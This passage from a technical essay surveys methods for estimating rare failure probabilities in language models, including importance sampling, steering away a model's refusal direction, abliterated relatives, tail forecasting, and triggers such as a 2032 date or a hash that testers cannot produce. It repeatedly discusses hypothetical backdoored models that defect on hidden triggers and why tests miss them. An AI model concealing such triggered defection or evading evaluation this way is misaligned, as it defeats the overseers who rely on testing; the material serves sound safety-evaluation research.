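That suits safety testing, where a large underestimate is the dangerous mistake. The chatbot's testers, who estimated $10^{-9}$ when the true value was about $10^{-6}$, would have scored about 993.

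The loss is also a proper scoring rule, so someone unsure of the true probability gets the best expected score by reporting its mean. For tokens spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$, that mean is about $1.1\times10^{-6}$. Guessing this number for every token would give an average loss of about 2.4, so a method has to score well below that to show it has learned much about individual tokens.

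### Results

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers | 4 layers, hexadecimal inputs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 | 2.48 |
| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 | 2.29 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 | 2.43 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 | 2.31 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 | 2.08 |

The first three columns are averages over the eight distributions. Both importance sampling methods beat QLD on average at every size. ITGIS is best on the one-layer model and gets steadily worse as the models grow, while MHIS is best on the other two. Wu and Hilton say this is because a straight-line approximation fits larger models less well, as those models respond more to combinations of tokens.

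The paper also gives squared errors on a logarithmic scale, which are easier to interpret than the losses. On the four-layer model, the estimates were typically off by a factor of about 5 for MHIS, 7 for ITGIS, 9 for QLD and 14 for a constant guess. The best method therefore improved on guessing, but was far from the 10% error that importance sampling can reach on textbook problems.

Performance also varied widely between distributions, which the averages don't show. On the four-layer model, MHIS scored 0.55 on prompts with a simple pattern to continue, but on hexadecimal strings both importance sampling methods barely beat the constant. ITGIS was also only slightly better than the constant on logarithmic error for these strings, with a typical factor of 13 against 16. MHIS was clearly better, with a factor of 6. A few severe underestimates could explain why this improvement doesn't appear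 in the Itakura–Saito loss, which penalizes underestimates heavily. A tester relying on MHIS would want to know about such cases.

### Hidden zeros and borrowed temperatures

Wu and Hilton computed the scores in the table after passing every estimate $z$ through a fitted curve, $az^c+b$, because the methods often returned zero, which would make the loss infinite. They chose $a$, $b$ and $c$ to minimise the loss, with a separate fit for each method and input distribution, and scored each token using a curve fitted to the other tokens.

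An estimate of zero therefore becomes $b$. A method that returned zero for every token would score about the same as the best constant guess (2.62 on the four-layer model) instead of scoring infinity. The fit is reasonable for comparing methods, and the paper's plots show the zeros, but it makes poor coverage look much less serious than it is. The fit also requires the true probabilities of many similar events. A tester who wants the probability of one catastrophic behaviour doesn't have these, and would be left with an estimate of zero.

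Choosing the temperature also required known probabilities. Wu and Hilton tried nine values from 0.2 to 5 and kept the one with the lowest loss on 100 tokens with probabilities between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-3}$. Naive sampling would find most such tokens within the same budget, so the tuning favoured temperatures suited to failures that are fairly easy to find. Rarer failures might need a stronger tilt. For ITGIS on the four-layer model and hexadecimal strings, the tuning selected a temperature of 5, which gives the weakest tilt of the nine, so the proposal may have stayed quite close to $p$. Wu and Hilton expect that tuning on more and rarer tokens would have moderately improved both methods.

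### What the walk can reach

In principle, the random walk in MHIS can reach any input that $p$ can produce, because each step gives every possible token some probability. In 3,072 steps, though, it mostly reaches inputs it can find by changing one token at a time to raise the target's logit.

A trigger like the chatbot's three-word phrase must occupy three particular positions in a 33-token input. If each word has a 1 in 10,000 chance under $p$, and neither the logit nor its gradient changes until all three are in place, the gradient can't guide the walk, which just redraws one random position at a time from $p$. The chance of completing the phrase in all 98,304 steps of the 32 walks is then about 1 in 110 million. Naive sampling with as many model runs would have 11 times that chance, because every draw replaces all three words, while only 3 steps in 33 redraw any of them.

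If each correct word raised the logit a little, the walk could find the phrase quickly. MHIS therefore works to the extent that near misses produce higher logits than ordinary inputs, and its success depends little on its support condition.

The recorded inputs may not reveal the problem. *Introduction to Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, a handbook chapter, uses the term "pseudo-convergence" for a walk that appears to have settled but has only explored the part of the space where it started. Running several walks from different starting points can expose this, but only if at least one starts in each separate part, which nobody can arrange without knowing the parts. Otherwise, according to the chapter, comparing the walks is worse than useless because it creates false confidence. The 32 walks in MHIS all start from ordinary draws from $p$, so they would almost certainly all start outside a rare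 defection region.

The experiment also favoured the importance sampling methods in ways that a test for defection would not. Each target token had come up at least five times in the brute-force run, because a smaller count would have put its measured probability below $10^{-9}$. The testers knew which token they were looking for and could read its logit on every input. Nobody had trained the models to hide anything. Wu and Hilton recognise that importance sampling is at least as hard as finding an input that triggers the behaviour, and they give a model that outputs a cryptographic hash as an example where no such search would succeed.

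They nevertheless suggest using low probability estimation to look for deceptive models, on an input distribution wide enough to give nonzero probability to anything the model might see in deployment. That would cover inputs that the target distribution leaves out. But widening the distribution makes any particular trigger rarer, so an importance sampling method would depend even more on its ability to find the trigger.

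### Random walks through whole replies

Single tokens are very different from the behaviour that worries testers, since a filter could block them. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) applied Markov chain sampling to complete passages of text. They used one fixed prompt, the opening of a children's story about a rhinoceros, and studied the 100-token continuations written by TinyStories-8M, a small model trained on simple stories. They measured each continuation's probability and its automated readability index, which uses word and sentence length to estimate the age needed to understand a text. Very difficult text serves as the unwanted behaviour because the model is supposed to write for children.

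Their method, transition path sampling, comes from chemistry. Each step cuts the current text at a random point and has the model write the rest again. When the walk targets difficult text, a more difficult version always replaces the current one, and an easier version replaces it with a probability that falls as the drop in difficulty grows. In an example from the slides of Dorman and colleagues, a drop in the index from 2.26 to 0.91 is accepted 87% of the time.

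The walks ran through ten bias strengths in each direction, from weak to strong. Dorman and colleagues then pooled the results with 200,000 unbiased continuations and reweighted the combined set as draws from a single mixture. The slides report probabilities as low as $10^{-14}$ from about a million samples, a gain of $10^8$ over direct sampling. The paper's histograms used about eight million continuations, which would put the gain closer to $10^7$.

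Nobody knows the true values that far into the tails, so there was no equivalent of the 4.3 billion brute-force runs. Dorman and colleagues made several other checks:

- They drew 4.2 million continuations directly from the model, which allows a comparison in the range that direct sampling can reach.
- They discarded the first tenth of each walk, and all samples at any bias strength where the Gelman–Rubin statistic was 1.1 or more. This statistic compares the differences between walks with the variation within each one, and is close to 1 when the walks look alike.
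- They made error bars by resampling whole walks, since neighbouring steps in a walk are not independent.
- They compared estimates from half of each run with those from the full run. Most changed little, but some in the tails changed by nearly their own size. They conclude that the tail estimates are probably of the right order of magnitude but could still change substantially.

These checks are sensible, but most of them use only the texts the walks visited. The Gelman–Rubin statistic compares walks with each other, so it cannot detect a region that all of them missed. Walks with a strong bias towards difficult text often got stuck in passages that repeated the syllable "ru" dozens of times. The method also has trouble changing how a text begins, because only a cut near the start can do that, and such a cut discards nearly everything that made the text unusual.

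The 200,000 unbiased continuations, drawn directly from the model, act as a defensive mixture. They make up about 3% of the roughly seven million samples that passed the checks, so no importance weight can exceed about 35. But the gain is narrow, because for a behaviour unrelated to readability, only these direct draws give firm coverage. If none of them showed the behaviour, the 95% upper limit on its probability would be $1.5\times10^{-5}$, even though the same study measures probabilities as low as $10^{-14}$ for difficult text.

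Applying the method to a safety property would also require a measure that rises gradually. Dorman and colleagues explain that the walks cannot work with a yes-or-no measure because it gives them nothing to move towards. They suggest a proxy, such as the number of words that hint at unsafe content. A model that wrote normal-looking code with one deliberate security hole might never trigger such a proxy. Dorman and colleagues leave safety measures and larger models to future work.

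### Missing failures next to the known ones

The Alignment Research Center concedes in *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, a post about Wu and Hilton's experiment, that more advanced sampling methods might have done better than ITGIS and MHIS. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) tested two such methods on a larger TinyStories model with 33 million parameters. They used Angell and colleagues' method and twisted sequential Monte Carlo, which learns to steer a text towards the rare event as the model writes it. The event was a story that a classifier scored as highly toxic, and they estimated its reference probability from about a million direct samples.

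For one prompt, the reference probability was $1.24\times10^{-5}$. Each of the two methods made 14,336 draws per run, and about 45% of those draws were hits. Over repeated runs, the estimates averaged $1.37\times10^{-5}$ and $1.67\times10^{-5}$, fairly close to the reference, but their standard deviations between runs were $4.3\times10^{-5}$ and $3.7\times10^{-5}$, about three and two times the averages. Naive sampling with as many draws would have had a standard deviation of $2.9\times10^{-5}$, so by that measure both methods were less reliable than naive sampling, despite producing thousands of hits per run. However, they returned zero in only 12.5% and 10.9% of runs, while naive sampling would have done so in 84%.

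For a different prompt, Liu and colleagues first counted only stories with a toxicity score of at least 5 as failures. After sampling, they lowered the threshold to 3 and reused the same draws.

| Method | Score of 5 or more | Score of 3 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling (reference) | $4.4\times10^{-5}$ | $2.9\times10^{-4}$ |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | $4.7\times10^{-5}$ | $1.1\times10^{-4}$ |
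| Angell and colleagues' method | $4.5\times10^{-5}$ | $1.2\times10^{-4}$ |

Both methods gave estimates within 8% of the reference on the failures they were built to find, but about 60% too low on the wider set, where they caught less than a third of the added failures. The missed stories were milder versions of the known ones and were scored by the same classifier, so this is an easier test than a defection region would be.

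Liu and colleagues propose an alternative that samples only from the original model. It generates many texts in parallel and periodically sorts the unfinished ones into groups. It then copies texts in promising groups and drops some from crowded ones, adjusting the weights so that each group's total weight stays the same. On the wider set of failures, four versions of this method had errors between 1% and 14%.

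The sorting limits how much coverage any region can lose. If the method divides $N$ texts equally among $M$ groups, no text can have a weight above about $M/N$, compared with $1/N$ in naive sampling. So on average, at least $N\,p(D)/M$ of the finished texts fall in any defection region $D$, the same minimum as a defensive mixture with a target share of $1/M$. The chance of seeing at least one such text is lower than with independent draws, because copies of the same opening tend to end the same way.

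## Proposals built from a weaker or less safe version of the model

Developers often have another version of a model that fails much more frequently than the one they plan to release, such as a copy saved earlier in training or one with some of its safety training undone. If testers use this version as the proposal, failures that naive sampling would almost never produce can become common, and the testers don't have to search for them from scratch.

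The approach assumes that the model fails in the same ways as its weaker or less safe relative. Let $p$ be the model's distribution and $u$ the relative's. Even if the relative fails a million times as often as the model overall, $u(D)$ can be far below $p(D)$ for some defection region $D$. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem "under-coverage".

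### Failure predictors learned from weaker agents

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) tested the idea on a simulated car, which failed if it hit a wall, and a simulated humanoid, which failed if it fell over. A typical fully trained humanoid fell about once in 110,000 episodes, so even 300,000 episodes, about as many as its whole training took, would be expected to produce only about three falls. The researchers therefore used data from earlier, less reliable versions to train a neural network that predicts the chance of failure $f(x)$ from the starting situation $x$.

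Their proposal was

$$q(x)\propto p(x)\sqrt{f(x)}.$$

The square root gives the lowest variance when the same start can lead to failure on one attempt and success on the next. If two starts are equally likely under $p$, one with a 1% chance of failure appears a tenth as often under $q$ as one that always fails. To sample from $q$, the tester draws a start from $p$ and keeps it with probability $\sqrt{f(x)}$.

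In the median case, finding a failure with the predictor took 198 times fewer episodes for the car and 3,100 times fewer for the humanoid. The gains were smaller for estimating the failure probability. Getting within a factor of 3 of the true value 95% of the time took 750 episodes instead of 11,000 for the car, and 15,000 instead of 510,000 for the humanoid.

Uesato and colleagues take these estimates as evidence of good coverage, because the variance would be very large if the proposal neglected some failures. But most runs would not reveal that variance, as the two-tail example showed. Their better evidence comes from comparing the estimates with the true probabilities, which they had measured with millions of naive episodes. Even so, an estimator that always missed a region with 60% of the failures could be within a factor of 3 of the true probability.

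A model's old failures can be a poor guide to its new ones. One humanoid did not fall when restarted from each position that had led to a fall in training, but it still fell from other positions. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is insufficient if the final agent's failures are nothing like those of its predecessors.

As a safeguard, they suggest running naive sampling in parallel with the same number of episodes. If naive sampling finds several failures, the tester uses its estimate, and otherwise the predictor's. This takes at most twice as many episodes as naive sampling alone, but it would rarely help the chatbot's testers. With 500,000 of their million draws from $p$, they would see at least one defection in 39% of runs, but three or more in only 1.4%. If "several" means three, they would nearly always have to discard the defections they had found, whereas a defensive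 mixture with the same draws would count them.

### Weakening a language model's refusals

Angell and colleagues built their less safe relative by weakening a language model's tendency to refuse. Their method has five steps:

1. Record the model's internal activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. The difference between the two averages gives a "refusal direction", and a separate set of instructions helps choose the best layer and token position to measure it.
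2. Remove part of this direction while the model writes. If $h$ is an activation vector and $r$ is the refusal direction with length 1, the steered activation is $h-\lambda\,r\,(r^{\top}h)$, where $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1.
3. At each token, mix the steered model's probabilities with the original model's, giving the original a share $a$.
4. After a set number of tokens, switch to the original model for the rest of the reply.
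5. Choose $\lambda$, $a$ and the switching point with the cross-entropy method.

A larger $\lambda$ makes harmful replies more common, but it also makes the less safe version differ more from the original, so the importance weights vary more. Mixing and switching bring the proposal closer to the original. Switching works because the proposal and the original give the same probabilities after the switch, so the weight depends only on the tokens before it.

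For the last step, Angell and colleagues generate replies with randomly chosen settings $\phi$ on a tenth of the requests. They then pick the settings that maximise

$$\sum_i w(x_i)\,h(x_i)\,\log q_\phi(x_i),$$

where $h(x_i)$ is 1 if a judge model classifies reply $x_i$ as harmful and 0 otherwise, and $w(x_i)$ is its importance weight. They use the resulting proposal for every request. Only harmful replies that the random settings produced can affect this choice, so the method can lock on to the failures it finds early, as it did in the two-tail example.

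They tested five models on the 313 harmful requests described in the first section, without any jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). For comparison, they drew 10,000 ordinary replies per request from each model. The last column of the table can be calculated from the column before it.

| Model | Most likely reply is harmful | At least one harmful reply in 10,000 | No harmful reply in 10,000 |
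|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% | 26.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% | 36.1% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% | 72.9% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% | 82.1% |

With 1,000 samples per request, the importance sampling estimates generally agreed with the brute-force ones. Angell and colleagues report that their method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than brute force, and that 500 samples are enough for probabilities of around $10^{-4}$. Brute force with 500 samples would miss a failure that rare about 95% of the time. For each of the five models, the automatically chosen proposal had a lower error than the proposals they tried with other steering strengths.

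The method also worked for two kinds of misbehaviour in reply to harmless questions. Angell and colleagues used 20 leading questions to test for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and 20 to test for made-up facts, and built steering directions for each trait. On both models they tried, importance sampling was at least as accurate as naive sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for sycophancy, which was rarer.

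### Estimates that 10,000 samples cannot check

The accuracy comparison left out every request for which brute force found no harmful reply. Judging by the table, these were about 73% of the requests for Phi-4 and 82% for Olmo-3-7B. The omission is understandable because a comparison of ratios can't include zeros, but it removes most of the cases for which a tester would need importance sampling. Angell and colleagues also raised every estimate below $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-6}$ in the comparison, which hides how far apart the lowest estimates were.

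The omission also makes the remaining brute-force values too high. Suppose the true probability is $10^{-5}$. There is a 9.5% chance that 10,000 draws include a harmful reply, and the brute-force estimate is then at least $10^{-4}$, ten times too high. A perfect importance sampling estimate would then look ten times too low. The comparison is more reliable for common failures. Ten harmful replies in 10,000 give an estimate of $10^{-3}$, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.0005 to 0.0018.

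Some of the published estimates are too small to check by brute force. For a question about how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimated probability of a harmful reply from Phi-4 was $5.0\times10^{-12}$. Naive sampling would need about 200 billion draws on average to produce one such reply. Finding no harmful replies in 10,000 draws gives an upper bound of only about $3\times10^{-4}$, which is 60 million times the estimate.

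When Angell and colleagues had another model reword this question in 25 ways, the estimate for Phi-4 on the most harmful version was $1.5\times10^{-3}$, 300 million times higher than on the original. For Qwen2.5-7B, the estimate rose from exactly zero to 14%. Phi-4 may be that sensitive to wording, or the steered model may rarely have produced the harmful replies that Phi-4 is most likely to give to the original question.

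A separate check with naive sampling shows that wording matters. For 100 of the requests, Phi-4 gave 100 ordinary replies to the original wording and 100 to the worst rewording. At least one reply was harmful for 5% of the original wordings and 31% of the worst rewordings. But a check with 100 replies mostly detects probabilities of about 1% or more, so it can't confirm a probability of $5\times10^{-12}$. In the test by Liu and colleagues described earlier, the importance sampling estimate was about 60% too low after they widened the definition of a failure, so the method can miss failures in practice.

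A further problem is that defection need not involve a refusal. Suppose a user makes an ordinary coding request, and the model would write a deliberate security hole into its answer once in a million replies. Weakening the refusal direction would probably leave that rate about the same, so 1,000 draws from the steered model would almost certainly miss the hole. The judge would also have to recognise it, and Angell and colleagues note that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could produce harmful behaviour that escapes detection.

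### Mixing tokens and mixing whole replies

Angell and colleagues say that mixing in the original model at every token ensures a finite KL divergence between the target and the proposal. That is correct, but finite can still be enormous. If the original model has a share $a$ at each token, the mixture gives every token at least $a$ times its original probability. For a reply of $T$ tokens,

$$q(x)\ge a^{T}p(x),\qquad\text{so}\qquad\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\le a^{-T}.$$

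With $a=0.1$ and $T=100$, the weight can be as large as $10^{100}$. The defensive mixture described earlier picks one model at the start and samples the whole reply from it, which limits the weight to $1/a=10$.

The weight reaches $10^{100}$ only if the steered model gives almost no probability to any token in the reply, but a much milder disagreement is enough to ruin coverage. Suppose the steered model gives each token of some harmful reply half its original probability. With $a=0.1$, the mixture gives each token $0.1+0.9\times0.5=0.55$ times its original probability. The probability of a 100-token reply is then $0.55^{100}$, or about $10^{-26}$, times its original value. By contrast, a defensive mixture would still produce the reply at least a tenth as often as the original model does.

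Switching to the original model after 10 tokens lowers the bound from $10^{100}$ to $10^{10}$. Without switching, a bound of 10 for a 100-token reply would require $a$ to be about 0.977, so the steered model would contribute only 2.3% of the mixture at each token.

To mix whole replies, the tester generates each reply with one of the models, then computes its probability under both. This takes no more computation than mixing tokens, which also requires both models' probabilities at every token. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses the safer kind of mixture to estimate error rates on benchmarks that models have almost mastered. It finds failure-prone questions with the cross-entropy method, then mixes the resulting proposal with the target distribution to keep the weights bounded.

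If a run of 1,000 draws with $a=0.1$ contains no defection of a given kind, the 95% upper limit on the probability of that kind of defection is 3%. This is a weak claim compared with an estimate of $5\times10^{-12}$, but it holds even if the steered model never defects in that way.

### A relative trained to produce a specified failure

Angell and colleagues need examples of harmful replies to choose their settings, and for sycophancy and made-up facts they also need examples to build the steering direction. These examples are hard to get if the failure is very rare. Yang and colleagues avoid this problem with Iterative Unalignment, which trains a copy of the model to produce the failure. The training changes the copy's weights to increase a substitute score, a smooth measure of how close the model is to failing. It needs no examples of the failure itself.

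Training the copy only to fail could make it concentrate on a few easily found versions of the event. Yang and colleagues therefore add a penalty for moving away from the original model's token probabilities, and adjust its strength according to the effective sample size.

The tests covered more than 300 events and two models, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. The events had probabilities as low as $10^{-9}$, and each had an independently measured reference value. For events between $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-9}$ that depended on particular tokens appearing, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as naive sampling, with training included. On the smaller model, 128 draws per estimate were enough after training. For events below $10^{-7}$, 95% of estimates were typically within a factor of about 16 of the reference.

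These are better tests of coverage than a comparison with 10,000 draws. A method that regularly missed most of an event's probability would have shown a large error, whatever its effective sample size. The tests also go far beyond the probabilities Angell and colleagues could verify. But Yang and colleagues could write down each event in advance and build a score that increased as the model came closer to it. The chatbot's testers could do this for ordinary failures, but not for a defection they hadn't thought of.

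Another kind of relative might help with failures that nobody has specified. Goodfire's *model diff amplification* compares a model before and after a round of training and exaggerates the change. At each token, it adjusts the logits as follows:

$$\ell_{\text{amplified}}=\ell_{\text{after}}+\beta\,(\ell_{\text{after}}-\ell_{\text{before}}),\qquad\beta>0.$$

If a round of training introduced a rare bad behaviour, amplifying the effects of that training can make the behaviour common without the tester having to specify it. The method was designed to find such behaviours, but a tester could also use the amplified model as a proposal. This proposal would still have poor coverage of a defection that was present before that round of training, or one that appears only on inputs nobody tries.

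### Extrapolating from the relative to the original

A less safe relative can also help without any importance weights. A 2026 experiment used Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, and an "abliterated" copy, which has its refusal direction removed. Let $\ell_p$ be the original model's logits and $\ell_u$ the copy's. Blending them gives a family of models between the two:

$$\ell_t=t\,\ell_p+(1-t)\,\ell_u.$$

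At $t=0$ this is the abliterated copy, and at $t=1$ it is the original. The procedure, which we can call path extrapolation, has three steps:

1. Start at $t=0.95$ and move towards the copy in steps of 0.05, drawing 10 replies at each step, until at least half comply with the harmful request.
2. Move back towards the original, drawing between 13 and 100 replies at each step, until a step produces no compliant replies.
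3. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of the compliance rate and extend it to $t=1$.

A simple case shows why a straight line might fit. Suppose the reply depends on a single choice between a compliant token and a refusing one. Blending the logits makes the odds of compliance

$$\left(\frac{p_{\text{comply}}}{p_{\text{refuse}}}\right)^{t}\left(\frac{u_{\text{comply}}}{u_{\text{refuse}}}\right)^{1-t},$$

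and the logarithm of this is exactly linear in $t$. When compliance is rare, the odds and the rate are nearly equal, so the logarithm of the rate is nearly linear too. A full reply involves many choices, and the straight line is then only an empirical pattern. In the experiment it held approximately for rates below 50%.

The test took harmful requests from the public HarmBench collection and kept those that Qwen 3 4B never complied with in 100 replies. It split these into two groups by whether the model complied at least once in 100,000 replies, and measured how well each method could tell the groups apart. Path extrapolation matched naive sampling with up to 30 times fewer replies, and did better than importance sampling.

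The score was AUROC, which depends only on how a method ranks the requests. If every estimate were 11 times too low, the score would be the same, so the result is better evidence that the method can pick out risky requests than that its probabilities are accurate. The importance sampling baseline was also easier to beat than it could have been, because it drew from the fully abliterated copy without the mixing, switching and tuned steering that Angell and colleagues use to control the weights.

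Path extrapolation is not guaranteed to be unbiased, because the fitted line may not end at the true rate. More draws make the line more precise, but if the true relationship is curved, the estimate converges on the wrong value. A tester may still prefer it, because an unbiased estimate with poor coverage is also wrong in nearly every run, and a fitted trend at least doesn't depend on a few very large weights.

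### An example with two insults

The two approaches share a blind spot, as a small example shows. Suppose testers want to know how often a model insults its user, and they treat each reply as a single choice between "buffoon", "numbskull" and a polite word. The model says "buffoon" once in 100,000 replies and "numbskull" once in a million, so the true insult rate is $1.1\times10^{-5}$. The less safe version says "numbskull" half the time and "buffoon" with probability $10^{-12}$. The blended models then behave as follows.

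| Position $t$ | "Numbskull" | "Buffoon" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (relative) | 0.5 | $10^{-12}$ | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.016 | $2\times10^{-10}$ | 0.016 |
| 0.6 | $2.5\times10^{-4}$ | $2\times10^{-8}$ | $2.5\times10^{-4}$ |
| 0.95 | $2.0\times10^{-6}$ | $4.6\times10^{-6}$ | $6.6\times10^{-6}$ |
| 1 (original) | $10^{-6}$ | $10^{-5}$ | $1.1\times10^{-5}$ |

With 100 draws at each position, testers would see few insults beyond about $t=0.3$, and all the insults they saw would be "numbskull". Even if they extrapolated that trend perfectly, they would predict $10^{-6}$, which is 11 times too low. "Buffoon" becomes the more common insult only close to the original model, where both insults are too rare to see without tens of thousands of draws.

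This error makes the model being tested look safer than it is. When a model can fail in several ways, the odds of failure are a sum of terms like the one above, one for each way. The logarithm of this sum curves upwards if the terms change at different rates, so a straight line fitted near the relative and extended to the model being tested underestimates the odds of failure.

Importance sampling from the same related model would usually give the same wrong answer. Half the draws would be "numbskull" with a weight of $2\times10^{-6}$, which gives an estimate of $10^{-6}$. A draw of "buffoon" would have a weight of 10 million, but only one in a billion runs of 1,000 draws would include it. Those rare runs make the estimate correct on average, whereas path extrapolation is never correct on average.

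### A cap on how far the proposal can depart

One suggested remedy is to limit how much more likely the proposal can make any token. At each step, the tester cuts the relative's probabilities down to at most $c$ times the original model's, then redistributes the excess among the other tokens. Over a whole reply, the limits multiply to a total $C$, so for any event $E$,

$$q(E)\le C\,p(E).$$

Good coverage needs a lower bound, $q(E)\ge a\,p(E)$, but the cap is an upper bound. It stops the proposal from producing "numbskull" too often but sets no minimum for how often it produces "buffoon". The cap therefore prevents very small importance weights $p/q$, but not the very large ones, which are the dangerous ones.

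In the insult example, two proposals can both respect the cap yet give "buffoon" very different probabilities. With $c=1{,}000$, "numbskull" falls from 0.5 to 0.001, which leaves 0.499 to redistribute. If the tester redistributes this in proportion to the relative's other probabilities, nearly all of it goes to the polite word, and "buffoon" rises only to $2\times10^{-12}$, five million times lower than its true rate. If the tester redistributes it in proportion to the original model's probabilities, "buffoon" rises to $5\times10^{-6}$, half its true rate.

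A cap could improve coverage indirectly if developers train the relative to fail as often as possible. Without a cap, the relative can reach a high failure rate by saying "numbskull" all the time. With a cap of $c=1{,}000$, it can reach only 0.1% by making "numbskull" more likely, but 1.1% if it also makes "buffoon" 1,000 times as likely. The best strategy is then to raise the probability of every failure by the same factor, which is also what the ideal proposal does. But training can only reward failures that the relative sometimes produces and the grader recognises, so the relative would not learn to fail in response to a trigger phrase that never comes up in training.

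The cap does guarantee a lower bound on the original model's failure rate, since rearranging the inequality gives $p(E)\ge q(E)/C$. If the total cap is 1,000 and the capped model fails in 10% of its replies, the original must fail in at least 1 in 10,000. Such a bound is useful evidence that a model is unsafe, but the total cap has to stay small. A cap of 2 at each of 100 tokens multiplies to about $10^{30}$, so the tester would need to track the running product and switch to the original model when it reaches a chosen limit.

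To get limits in both directions, the tester could combine the capped proposal with the original model in a defensive mixture. The share drawn from the original model would set a minimum, which the cap alone does not provide.

### Failures missing from the evaluation set

Testers also extrapolate from the requests they have tried to those they haven't. Angell and colleagues did this with 7,725 rewordings of 309 harmful requests. They used the estimates for 30% of the rewordings to predict the highest probability of harm among the other 70%. If $Q$ is the probability of a harmful reply to a random request, the chance that at least one of $n$ new requests exceeds a threshold $\tau$ is

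$$1-P(Q\le\tau)^n.$$

The predictions were accurate, but the test was easy. If the split was random across individual rewordings, as their description suggests, practically every original request had versions on both sides. The formula also can't measure risk above the highest tested value when testers estimate $P(Q\le\tau)$ by the share of tested requests below the threshold. For any threshold above that value, the estimate is 1, so the predicted risk is zero however many requests the model receives after release.

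In 2025, Jones and colleagues introduced a method that can predict risk scores higher than any in the sample. It scores each tested request, takes the ten highest scores, and plots the logarithm of the share of requests at or above each one. It then fits a straight line to these points and extends it to predict the highest score among the number of requests expected in deployment.

Schwarzer and Niekum worked out when this forecast goes wrong in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (2026). For a smooth distribution of scores with an exponential tail, it tends to be too high, which is the safer error. With ten scores and a deployment 100 times the size of the evaluation, it is too high by an average of about a third of the true increase in the worst score.

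The forecast can be far too low if a rare group of high-risk inputs appears in deployment but not in the evaluation. Let $\varepsilon$ be the group's share of all inputs, $m$ the size of the evaluation and $N$ the size of the deployment. The chance that this happens is about

$$e^{-m\varepsilon}\left(1-e^{-N\varepsilon}\right).$$

If the chatbot's testers evaluated 100,000 conversations before a deployment of a billion, they would have a 90% chance of missing the trigger phrase. If they missed it, their scores would not show that they had.

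Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model so that its failures become easier to forecast. They fine-tune it to narrow the gap between the predicted and actual worst scores, and block any change that would narrow it by making the model riskier. They tested this on Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model instructed never to reveal a secret password. Most prompts were moderately difficult attempts to extract the password, and about 0.3% were much stronger attacks optimised by computer. An evaluation set of 44 prompts usually contained none of the stronger attacks, while a deployment set of 891 contained about three on average.

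Before fine-tuning, the forecast of the worst leak probability was typically off by a factor of about 57. Afterwards it was off by a factor of 1.8, and the worst leak probability had fallen by about 40 orders of magnitude. In a smaller trial on an 8-billion-parameter model, the typical error fell only from a factor of 12 to 9. Another test of the method used a simple navigation task in which about 0.15% of the maps were full of traps. In that test, the squared forecast error fell by a factor of 14, and the worst-case loss fell to less than a third of its original value.

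Schwarzer and Niekum tested the language model on passwords it hadn't seen in training, but they used the same kinds of attack. The fine-tuning data included the strong attacks, so the model could learn to resist them and the forecast could improve. A developer who doesn't know about a trigger phrase can't include it in the training data.

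## Date, hash and factoring triggers that testers cannot produce

Even a developer who knows a model's trigger may be unable to test for it, because some triggers are easy to describe but very hard to produce. Alignment researchers have discussed three examples: evidence that the year is 2032, a string with a particular hash, and the prime factors of a particular large number.

### A model that waits for 2032

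In an example from Hilton, a model works out the current year from every input, perhaps from the dates on newspaper articles. It behaves exactly as its developers want until it concludes that the year is 2032, and then does something completely different.

If the target is this year's traffic, $p(D)$ is the possibly tiny chance that the model mistakes an ordinary conversation for one from 2032. In 2032, nearly every conversation would be in $D$.

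How far a tester can raise $q(D)$ depends on how the model judges the date. If the model only reads a date field, the tester can change that field, and $q(D)$ is close to 1. If it reads whole articles, changing the dates in them may not be enough. Hilton expects an intelligent model to spot the inconsistencies and infer that it is being tested. He proposes randomising whatever the testers don't know. For example, they can't know who will be president in 2032, so they pick a name at random, do the same for other details, and hope that some combination convinces the model.

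Suppose the model checks $k$ details, and a random choice passes each check with probability $s$, independently of the others. Then $q(D)=s^k$. With three checks and $s=1/100$, $q(D)$ is $10^{-6}$, so a million draws have a 63% chance of including at least one convincing combination. With ten such checks, $q(D)$ is $10^{-20}$, too small for a feasible number of draws to be likely to include one.

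But the model doesn't know who will be president either. If it rejected 99 out of 100 plausible names, it would probably reject the real one too and miss the real 2032. To make this precise, let $r$ be the distribution of real inputs in 2032, and suppose the testers' generator gives every input at least $1/C$ of its probability under $r$. Then

$$q(D)\ge\frac{r(D)}{C}.$$

A model that reliably recognises the real 2032 has $r(D)$ close to 1, so a realistic enough generator will sometimes produce inputs that the model misclassifies as real. But $C$ may be enormous, because real inputs contain patterns that nobody can forecast and patterns, such as months of consistent email, that take a lot of work to imitate.

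Testers may also be able to refine one detail at a time. If the model's stated guess about the year moves closer to 2032 whenever a detail is convincing, they can try 100 candidates for each of three details separately, which takes 300 attempts instead of the roughly one million needed to try every combination. The hash and factoring triggers give no such feedback.

### A string with a given hash

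A hash function turns an input into a short string of bits, and is quick to compute but hard to reverse. SHA-256, a widely used one, produces 256 bits. Suppose someone picks a secret string of 256 random bits and builds a model that contains the string's hash but not the string itself. The model hashes any 256-bit string in its prompt and defects if the result matches the stored hash.

A tester could draw strings uniformly. Each one then has probability

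$$q(x)=2^{-256}\approx 8.6\times10^{-78}.$$

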